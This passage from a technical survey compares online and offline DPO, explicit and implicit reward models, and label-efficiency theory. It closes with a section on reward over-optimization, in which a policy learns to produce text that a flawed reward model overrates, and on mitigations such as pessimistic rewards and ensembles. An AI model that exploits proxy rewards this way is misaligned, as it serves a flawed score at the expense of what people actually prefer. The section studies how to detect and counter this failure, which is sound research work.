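If the reward for summaries is simple, a small network should be able to learn it. Swamy and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They used policies with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and up to 25 summaries per post. They again used GPT-4o as the judge.

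The size of the reward model made almost no difference, but a larger policy produced better results. The smallest reward model picked summaries for the largest policy about as well as one five times its size, and the largest reward model gave the smallest policy no visible advantage.

This fits the hypothesis, but a larger reward model might not help for other reasons. All the reward models learned from the same comparisons, and people often disagree about summaries. If too few labels or too much noise in them limited accuracy, extra parameters would have made little difference even for a complicated reward. The low sampling temperature also meant that the reward models were mostly choosing between similar summaries. A reward model small enough to fail would have been more informative, because its size could then be compared with that of the smallest policy that writes good summaries.

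Shi and colleagues read the same result as evidence that a small policy network can't represent the best policy. They also point to OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction following, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Both readings could be right, since a complicated policy may be harder both to represent and to learn. But they differ on how much additional labels would help, because labels can help a network learn a policy but don't change which policies it can represent.

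### Two-word summaries

The hypothesis also predicts that online training will lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, Swamy and colleagues made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of the usual 53. This comes close to the case where a completion is a single token, so there are no later tokens to predict and the best policy follows directly from the rewards of the possible tokens. They had no human preferences for such short summaries, so they used GPT-4o to write the training pairs, pick the winners, write the reference summaries and judge the results.

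The starting policy won 6.3% of its comparisons. Offline DPO raised this to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it only to 23.2%. With ordinary summaries, the same extra round added almost ten percentage points. Lower win rates don't fully explain the difference, because the odds of winning rose by 8% in this test and by 47% with ordinary summaries. Swamy and colleagues used 6,000 posts for this test, so the standard error of each win rate is about half a point and the small gain may be real.

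Shortening the summaries makes them easier to write, but it also lets a dataset cover them better, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than 50-word ones. Song and colleagues' coverage explanation therefore also predicts a smaller gap. In addition, when a policy writes 25 two-word summaries at a low temperature, many are probably identical. If the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries are the same, the policy learns nothing from the pair.

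The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. GPT-4o, not the policy, wrote the offline training pairs, so if that idea were right, a round of the policy's own samples should have helped.

### ROUGE-L as the reward

In the second task, Swamy and colleagues made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, an automatic score of how much of a summary's wording appears, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "first date at the beach needs advice" and the summary is "needs advice on beach date", the longest shared sequence is "needs advice". That is two of the summary's five words and two of the reference's seven, which gives a score of 0.33.

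Neither the policy nor the reward model is given the reference summary. According to Swamy and colleagues, an exact reward model would therefore have to contain a table of the reference summaries for every post. Anyone with that table could produce a perfect summary by copying from it, so judging a summary would be no easier than writing one.

Each training pair consisted of the summaries with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores among 25 sampled from the starting policy for the same post. Offline DPO on these pairs reached an average score of 0.354 on new posts. Adding a round of online DPO, with a reward model fitted to the same pairs, gave 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO gave 0.358.

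The starting policy had also written every summary in Swamy and colleagues' narrow dataset, and a round of online DPO still improved the offline policy there, so the origin of the pairs can't explain why the gain vanished.

A more serious objection is that no reward model could have learned this reward. A model can't tell from a new post and its summary which words one particular person chose for the reference. At most, it can learn the average score a summary would get against the various references people might have written, and that average could be quite simple. Swamy and colleagues needed a task whose reward is complicated but learnable. This reward may instead combine a simple learnable part with a lot of noise. If so, online DPO may have failed because the reward model could hardly tell the policy's samples apart.

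The second offline pass counts somewhat against this objection. It improved the score on new posts, so the pairs still contained something useful that the online round didn't extract, but the improvement was very small (0.004).

Shi and colleagues cite the same experiment to support their theorem that online DPO can't always improve on offline DPO when the policy network can't represent the best policy. The best policy for ROUGE-L would have to reproduce references it was never given, so the network can't represent it. But the theorem also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, which is equally impossible here. The second offline pass also suggests that DPO hadn't reached the limit of what the network could do.

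A cleaner test would keep summaries at their normal length and compute the reward from the post and the summary alone, using formulas of increasing complexity. If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should shrink steadily as the formula gets more complex.

Swamy and colleagues also expect, based on this hypothesis, that online DPO's lead would vanish with unlimited labels. Enough comparisons would determine the best choice at every point in every summary, so even a perfect verifier would add nothing. The lead held steady in their own data, and they infer that summarisation needs far more labels than they had. They also suggest that reward models may grow more complicated with more data while remaining simpler than their policies. Neither a steady lead nor a shrinking one would contradict the prediction, which makes it hard to refute.

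### Counting labels

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had already compared how many labels the two routes need. In its setting, a reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of a response, and a policy's log-probabilities are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons, limited data make the learned policy fall short of the highest possible reward by about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Both routes also lose reward in proportion to β because they keep the policy close to the reference policy.

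If developers set β to √(d_P/n), DPO's shortfall becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. If the reward needs 1,000 and the policy 4,000, DPO needs four times as many labels to do equally well. But Nika and colleagues find that if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the available features, RLHF has an extra error that more labels can't reduce, while developers can limit DPO's corresponding error by their choice of β.

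This can't explain an advantage when the reward model and the policy have equally many parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that a gap can still exist in that case if the reward is sparse, meaning that only k of the d features affect it. For example, people choosing a phone may care only about the price and a few other things. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who found that a reward model built on a frozen network could work well using only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features.

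In Shi and colleagues' construction, every text has two tokens. The reward is a weighted sum of the first token's features, with only k nonzero weights, plus a single feature of the second token. The second token's feature also depends on the first token, through a sum that can involve all d of the first token's features.

Once both tokens are present, the reward model can use this feature directly, so it only has to learn the k weights. The policy has to choose the first token before the second exists. To choose well, it must predict the feature's value, so its weights for the first token have to include the whole sum. The sparse reward therefore implies a dense policy, much as a single preference about the beach affected the choice of the first word.

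The theorem measures error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences between the texts in the dataset's pairs. Up to constants, the errors are

reward model: k log d / n

DPO: d / n

If k = 205 (5%) of d = 4,096 features matter, then k log d is 205 × 8.32 = 1,705. The ratio of the two errors is 4,096 / 1,705, or about 2.4, so DPO would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The ratio is 2.9 at one end of Yao and colleagues' range and 1.6 at the other. If more than about 12% of the features matter, the reward model has no advantage under this formula. These figures indicate only a rough scale because the theorem does not specify the constants.

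### How far the separation reaches

Shi and colleagues choose the features and also give both learners the correct weights for the second token. In every text in the dataset, the second token repeats the first. Shi and colleagues' proof doesn't extend directly to texts of three or more tokens, although they expect the same difficulty there.

Achieving the reward model's error of k log d / n also requires a method that considers every possible choice of k features, and there are more than 10^350 ways to choose 205 features from 4,096. Shi and colleagues also analyse a fast method, which penalises large weights, but its guaranteed error is √(k log d / n). In the example, this is worse than d / n once there are more than about 10,000 comparisons. Their proof that DPO can't beat d / n applies only when n is at least roughly d², or 17 million comparisons, so at these values the theorem establishes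 no advantage for a reward model fitted by the fast method.

The guarantees are weaker still for the finished policies. The lower bound on DPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/n, while the upper bound on RLHF's shrinks only as 1/√n, so with enough labels the theorem no longer shows that RLHF does better.

The proof also treats the policy's weights for the first token as entirely unknown, which makes DPO's problem harder than necessary. The dense part of those weights can be calculated from the features and the reference policy, without any human judgements. A learner could subtract that part and look for a sparse remainder, as the reward model does, but standard DPO uses labels to learn the dense part too. The separation is therefore compatible with the data processing inequality, because both learners receive the same information about preferences but DPO has to use it to estimate more unknowns.

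Developers don't train real reward models to find sparse weights either, so the theorem applies in practice only if gradient descent tends to find simple rewards by default. Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis depends on the same assumption.

Shi and colleagues tested the prediction by training one copy of GPT-2-large with DPO and another as an explicit reward model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They trained separate models on judgements of which answer was better and of which was safer, and every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. With fewer comparisons, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one on both kinds of judgement.

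The theory predicts this pattern, and unlike their comparison of finished policies, this test gave both learners the same labels. But it used one small model, and it can't show that sparsity caused the result. The explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. This difference could affect the result even if the reward and the policy were equally simple. Razin and colleagues also dispute that a policy has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them.

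## Does the reward model's advantage come from how it reads text?

Part of the reward model's advantage probably comes from how it turns text into a score. Even when an explicit and an implicit reward model start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, the explicit one usually ranks new answers more accurately. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose that implicit reward models depend too much on the particular words in an answer. They reject the simple-reward hypothesis as an explanation of the accuracy gap. Under that hypothesis, the implicit model does worse because it is also a policy, and good policies are hard to learn.

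### The accuracy gap

Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same summary comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The first was an explicit reward model, the second scored a summary by its log-probability under the policy, without a reference policy, and the third used DPO's log-ratio. On held-out human comparisons, the explicit reward model was the most accurate, followed by the plain log-probability and then DPO's log-ratio. The reference policy therefore explains only part of the gap between DPO's log-ratio and the explicit reward model.

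The three ranked in the same order when Swamy and colleagues used them for best-of-N sampling with large N. DPO's implicit reward model could still pick out better summaries from those the DPO policy had written, but the explicit reward model was significantly better at it. Swamy and colleagues see this gap as support for the simple-reward hypothesis.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had earlier found a gap mainly on unfamiliar data. They trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, using base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model won about half the time (52%). On other datasets it won more than 90% of the time, although its average lead was only 3 percentage points and its largest was 7.

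The explicit reward model also did better when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers. Changing the model that writes the answers matters for online training, where a reward model trained on old answers has to score the current policy's answers.

Lin and colleagues then used the explicit and implicit reward models as judges in online DPO. They fitted both to the UltraFeedback dataset and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy for two rounds on its own samples. Offline DPO had already raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. The online rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit judge but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both runs sampled from the policy and neither had fresh labels, so most of the benefit depended on the judge. The exact difference may not carry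 over to other settings, because the test used one small model and the implicit judge was trained for two passes, compared with one for the explicit judge.

Public reward models show a similar gap. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of the same size, scored 68.0. Their developers trained them on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

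### Judging answers without being able to write them

An implicit reward model gives an answer a higher score by making it more probable. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can still score correct answers highly without becoming likely to write them. Correct answers therefore need not be hard for the model to judge just because they are hard for it to write.

Their proof constructs a policy for a task with correct and incorrect answers. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This makes the implicit reward of every correct answer δ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the policy ranks every such pair correctly. But its chance of writing a correct answer is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference policy's.

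Suppose the reference policy gets the answer right once in a million attempts, and δ and β are both 1. The new policy judges answers perfectly, but it gets the answer right fewer than three times in a million attempts.

The factor can also be enormous. With the same δ and β = 0.1, the new policy is right about 2% of the time. With β = 0.01, the value Razin and colleagues use in their experiments, it is right almost every time. Any policy that scores every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one must multiply the odds of a correct answer by at least e^(δ/β). A margin of 0.01 would rank everything correctly and keep the chance of a correct answer below three in a million, but DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The theorem therefore shows that a policy can rank answers correctly and still almost never generate a correct one, but it leaves open whether training produces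 such a policy.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be hard in general, but checking a proposed one is easy because each step only has to follow an existing link.

They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points and at least one such cycle. Each training pair contained one ordering of the points that formed a cycle and one that did not. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from Pythia-1B and averaged the results over three runs.

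| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles written | – | 0 |

The difference in test accuracy amounts to fewer than three pairs in 200, so it would be unwise to conclude that the implicit model is the better judge. But it was clearly not a worse one, and it couldn't write a single cycle for any of the training or test networks. (Razin and colleagues drew one sample per network in each run, which can't rule out a success rate of, say, one in 10,000.)

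A simple way of checking routes may explain the result. An implicit reward model could lower the probability of each step that doesn't follow a link, then add up the log-probabilities. This would identify the bad route in nearly every pair without any planning. A policy that wrote routes by the same rule would follow one link after another and could easily reach a dead end. Razin and colleagues didn't establish that their model works this way, but the example shows how ranking complete answers can be easier than choosing the first step of a new one.

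### Learning about words and learning about meanings

Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from how one training step changes the scores of other answers. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, that captures much of the meaning of the text so far. An explicit reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation at the end of the answer. An implicit reward model calculates the probability of each token in the answer from the representation just before it, using a separate set of weights for every token in the vocabulary.

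To keep the analysis simple, Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only these final weights. If h(y) is the representation of an answer y, one step on a pair changes the explicit reward of some other answer z in proportion to

h(z) · [h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer)]

The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The score of z therefore rises if its representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected answer's, even if z shares no words with either.

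The corresponding formula for an implicit reward model compares every token of z with every token of the two training answers. Each comparison has a weight of

[1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p − q + s

where p is the probability of z's token at the training answer's position, q is the probability of the training answer's token at z's position, and s measures how far the two sets of next-token probabilities overlap. If the tokens differ but both are likely in the same place, as synonyms are, p and q are large and the weight is negative. A step that raises the preferred answer can then lower a paraphrase of it.

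Suppose a prompt asks a model whether it agrees with a statement, and the model answers "yes" 40% of the time, "sure" 40%, "no" 10% and "never" 10%. A labeller prefers "yes" to "no". Suppose also that the explicit reward model's representation contains a single relevant number for agreement, which is 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −0.9 for "never" and −1 for "no". The table shows the direction and relative size of the changes after one small step. The units of the two columns are not comparable.

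| Answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| "sure" | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| "never" | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| "no" | −2.0 | −1.3 |

For "sure", the overlap s is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.34. The weight of its comparison with "yes" is −0.4 − 0.4 + 0.34 = −0.46, and with "no" it is −0.4 − 0.1 + 0.34 = −0.16. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.3. The calculation for "never" gives the same result, so the implicit reward model has learned nothing about whether "sure" or "never" is better. "Sure" has also become less likely, although it means the same as the answer the labeller preferred.

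Razin and colleagues turn this example into a theorem about one-token answers. The theorem assumes that both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs and that the hidden representations stay fixed. Under these assumptions, an implicit reward model trained by gradient descent stays at exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as answers in training. An explicit one can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones. In practice, an implicit reward model is less limited, because training also changes the representations, so some of what the model learns about one word can carry over to another.

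A related problem arises when an implicit reward model is used to score unfinished answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the total reward for a whole answer to that answer's label, while scoring a partial answer uses only part of the total. The labels don't directly determine how the total should be divided between tokens.

### Paraphrased answers

To test the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues took statements from a dataset about personality and wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed. This time they trained all the weights of four small language models (up to 1.5 billion parameters each) to prefer agreement. They then tested the models on the original answers and on new ones with the same meanings.

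Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, including for statements they had not seen. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit ones almost always preferred the wrong answer. Their accuracy was about 0.02, while guessing would have given 0.5.

The choice of phrases probably made this result more extreme. Both agreeing paraphrases began with "My response would be". Two of the four original disagreeing answers also began with "My", while none of the agreeing ones did. A model that had learned to avoid "My" as an opening would therefore rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. This is the kind of dependence on wording that Razin and colleagues describe, but the accuracy might have been much higher with other paraphrases. The experiment used only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, so it tested very few pairs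 of answers, however many statements it used.

### Six models and two kinds of change

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 comparisons of general chat from UltraFeedback and, in a separate experiment, on 1,000 comparisons of answers to maths problems from RewardMATH. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers and to translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy over the six models and three runs.

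| Test data | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on maths: explicit | Trained on maths: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
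| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on chat, the explicit reward models were better than the implicit ones at judging chat responses, however the responses were worded. On maths and code, the implicit models did as well or better. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The explicit models' advantage is therefore limited to judging new answers to familiar kinds of prompt, which is what online training on the original prompts requires.

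The maths results fit the word-level explanation well. After training on maths, the implicit reward models were nearly perfect on new RewardMATH answers but no better than chance on RewardBench's maths questions, which are worded differently. Implicit reward models trained on chat had scored 73.7% on those same RewardBench questions.

The translation results fit this explanation less well. Translating an answer changes almost every word, so it should hurt the implicit reward models most. But the explicit models lost more accuracy, partly because they started higher, and their lead shrank from 10.6 points on the original answers to 2.9 in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Implicit reward models were less accurate on the altered answers, which is why Razin and colleagues call them less robust, but their accuracy didn't fall more on average than the explicit models' did.

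Training set size may also matter. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons for five epochs, until both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Swamy and colleagues trained on about 92,900 comparisons for one epoch. Memorising a small dataset gives a model more opportunity to learn accidental features of the wording.

### Ruling out other differences

The two kinds of reward model differ in other ways that could explain the gap. An explicit one scores an answer from its final representation, while an implicit one also uses the representations of unfinished text, which may be misleading. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on the average of the representations in an answer, and an implicit one without a reference policy. The accuracy gap remained in both cases, although they tried these variants with only one 8-billion-parameter model.

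Another variant asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This score is also a token probability, but the token isn't part of the answer being judged. After training on chat, these models resembled explicit reward models, with 71.4% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 66.6% on the paraphrases and translations. The problem therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens.

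Razin and colleagues also found that the explicit reward models separated the two answers in a pair more widely, with an average gap of 1.01 standard deviations on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.81 for the implicit ones. This could help reinforcement learning, because earlier work by Razin and others proved that reinforcement learning improves a policy slowly when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's answers.

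### What this means for the simple-reward hypothesis

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. They attributed the lower accuracy of implicit reward models to the difficulty of learning a good policy, but in this experiment an implicit reward model judged responses very accurately without becoming a good policy. A policy can fit the comparisons without learning how each opening is likely to continue.

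The hypothesis about finished policies is still plausible. Offline training on the cycles produced a model that was good at judging them but useless at writing them, as we would expect if models learn a simple rule from comparisons much more easily than they learn to plan. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, and dispute only that it explains the difference in accuracy.

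Razin and colleagues also did not test how many labels each kind of reward model needs, since they used one training set of fixed size for each task. Shi and colleagues still cite those accuracy results as support for their theorem that learning a sparse reward takes fewer labels than learning its policy. Razin and colleagues object that the theorem requires an unusual kind of reward model and a fitting method tailored to one particular reward. Shi and colleagues did vary the number of labels in their GPT-2 experiment, and the explicit reward model did better when labels were scarce. But this result also follows from the word-level explanation, because a learner that treats each wording separately needs more comparisons to cover them all.

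The two explanations can both be true. In Shi and colleagues' construction, learning about one word can carry over to another because the policy doesn't have separate weights for each token, yet DPO still needs more labels. In Razin and colleagues' theorem for one-token answers, the implicit reward model fails even though there is no future text to plan for.

Swamy and colleagues' experiments don't separate the explanations cleanly either. Online DPO gave no benefit when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the exact words of a reference summary. Under the simple-reward hypothesis, this is because the reward is complicated, but a reward model that generalises across wordings should also lose its advantage when the exact wording matters. The small benefit with two-word summaries is harder to reconcile with the word-level explanation, which predicts a large accuracy gap even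 for one-word answers. However, duplicate samples may also have kept that benefit small.

A sharper test would reward full-length summaries for containing the exact word "beach". This reward is simple, but a policy has to plan for it, so the simple-reward hypothesis predicts that online training will need fewer labels than DPO. If the advantage comes mainly from the reward model recognising paraphrases, the advantage should shrink, because a paraphrase without the word gets no reward.

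### Repairing DPO without a reward model

If DPO's weakness comes from using the policy's own probabilities as rewards, loosening the link between the two should help. Gopalan and colleagues do this with AuxDPO, which adds adjustable offsets to the implicit rewards in DPO's loss. The offsets don't affect the policy's outputs. AuxDPO allows only offsets that wouldn't change which policy RLHF produces, at least when β is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point.

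AuxDPO's offsets can correct the error in the example with three styles of summary, where DPO favoured formal summaries over the better casual ones. The true rewards were 2 for formal, 3 for casual and 1 for the mixture, but near the starting point the policy's single parameter can express only implicit rewards of the form α, −α and 0. AuxDPO can add the same offset to formal and casual and any offset to the mixture. With α = −0.5, an offset of 2.5 for formal and casual, and an offset of 1 for the mixture, the totals are 2, 3 and 1, which fit the comparisons perfectly. The negative α moves the policy towards casual summaries, as RLHF would.

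Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO also consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in experiments with real language models. A modified version of DPO can therefore make better use of a dataset without a separate reward model. But AuxDPO corrects for rewards that the policy cannot represent, so its success supports Shi and colleagues' account of restricted policies more than it supports explanations based on simple rewards or sensitivity to wording.

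## What happens when the policy samples where the reward model is wrong?

A policy trained on a reward model's scores learns to write whatever scores highly, including text that people would dislike. The scores keep rising, while the real quality of the text first improves and then gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. It can happen even when the reward model is accurate on its own dataset, because training the policy changes which completions the reward model has to score.

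### How a policy finds an overrated summary

Suppose again that people have compared only summaries B and A of the beach post, and not the long, rambling summary C. The reference policy writes B 50% of the time, A 49.9% and C 0.1%, and the true rewards are 1 for B, 0 for A and −3 for C. The reward model scores B and A correctly, but its score for C depends on what it learned from other posts. If longer summaries usually won on those posts, the model might give C a 5.

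Lowering β weakens the KL penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high scores. The table shows the best policy for each β according to the reward model.

| | B | A | C | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| β = 2 | 61.7% | 37.4% | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| β = 1 | 67.7% | 24.9% | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.5 | 14.1% | 1.9% | 84.0% | 4.34 | −2.38 |

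At first the policy mainly replaces A with B, which people like. But C has the highest score, so its share grows fastest, and eventually it makes up most of the output. In a real training run, the policy writes C by chance, the reward model gives it a 5, and the algorithm makes its tokens more probable. The policy then writes C more often, which gives the algorithm more chances to reinforce it.

Scoring more samples with the same model can't reveal the mistake, because it gives every copy of C a 5. If developers turn these scores into labels, they will label C as better than A in every pair, and a new reward model fitted to those pairs will learn the same error. A person comparing the two would choose A about 95% of the time, but the reward model puts that probability below 1%, so a handful of new human labels would expose the mistake.

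### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive because every stage of training requires many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true result.

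They optimised in two ways, with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how fast the policy improves at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors cancel that improvement.

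The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1, at d = 2 and a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak would occur when choosing the best of about 150 samples. The gold score would return to zero at d = 4, twice the distance of the peak.

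For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b − b · log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at a divergence of 20. Reducing b to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.2 and moves it to a divergence of 41.

Larger proxies had roughly this effect. In reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew while a hardly changed, so the peak was higher and further out. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

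Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be accurate near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from selecting on noise. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, picking the highest score also favors high noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. But true quality still rises with the score, however hard one selects, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold scores to proxies failing on text unlike their training data, as with summary C.

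In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. Developers still have to decide where to stop, and they can't use the proxy's score to do so because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. In their experiments on fresh labels, Asghari and colleagues used some outside judgements to find the peak even for their "offline RLHF" baseline. They saved the policy at regular intervals and kept the version that did best with the simulated labeller on 1,000 test prompts.

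DPO and similar methods skip the reward model, but they get worse in much the same way when the policy moves far from its reference, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### How far can a fixed dataset take a policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. After M comparisons, and with the policy at most a KL divergence of K from the starting policy, the average reward can rise by at most

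σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on data depends on how many answers were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so the best possible policy picks the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of N normal variables grows only as √(2 log N). If σ and p are both 1, the limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by about a quarter.

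This bound covers every way of using the comparisons, including sampling from the policy and imputing labels, so it resembles the data processing inequality with reward in place of bits. It also suggests that the policy's KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. But the bound assumes that a judgement on one answer gives no information about any other. Real reward models generalise between similar texts, so the bound isn't a strict limit for them.

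Aouad and colleagues tested experimentally whether the same growth appears anyway. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each proxy they chose the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

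A curve in plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore much stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. These tests did not involve people or full reinforcement learning.

### Pessimistic reward models and ensembles

If the comparisons don't determine C's score, developers can assume it is low. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this with PET, a method that adjusts an ordinary reward model before the policy trains on it. At each step, the starting policy generates 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then lowers the top answer's score relative to that of an answer from a reference policy, while keeping the reward model's predictions of the human choices accurate.

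In the beach example, the model would pick C whenever it appeared among the 64 summaries, and training would lower C's score. No comparison involves C, so lowering its score doesn't directly reduce accuracy. B's score can't fall far, because the model still has to predict that people prefer B to A.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, judged by a larger language model, with the policy's KL divergence in brackets.

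| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. A policy can therefore move far from its reference and still write good summaries. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with its usual penalty, so PET mostly replaced the penalty with another safeguard. In a direct comparison, judges preferred the PET policy's summaries to the ordinary PPO policy's somewhat more often than not.

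PET uses samples from a policy without learning whether people like them. It finds text that the reward model scores highly and lowers those scores as a general precaution, which would also lower the score of an excellent summary that nobody had compared. The theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. It ensures a result close to that of any best-of-N policy that the dataset covers well, but does not extend to better policies outside the data.

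More data reduces this shortfall slowly. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) analyse a pessimistic method for tasks with H steps and a single judgement at the end. Its shortfall is proportional to H²/√n for n judged attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. They prove that no method can improve on this rate when each judgement is a numerical score. In their hard case, the result of each action is entirely predictable, as it is in text generation, so the difficulty lies in the judgements rather than in learning what each action does.

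*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed training several reward models and optimising against them conservatively, for example by using the lowest score. If three models disagreed about C, scoring it 5, 1 and −2, the policy would receive −2, and training would not push it towards C. If all three scored it 5, the ensemble would not help. Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share an error, such as scoring longer responses too highly.

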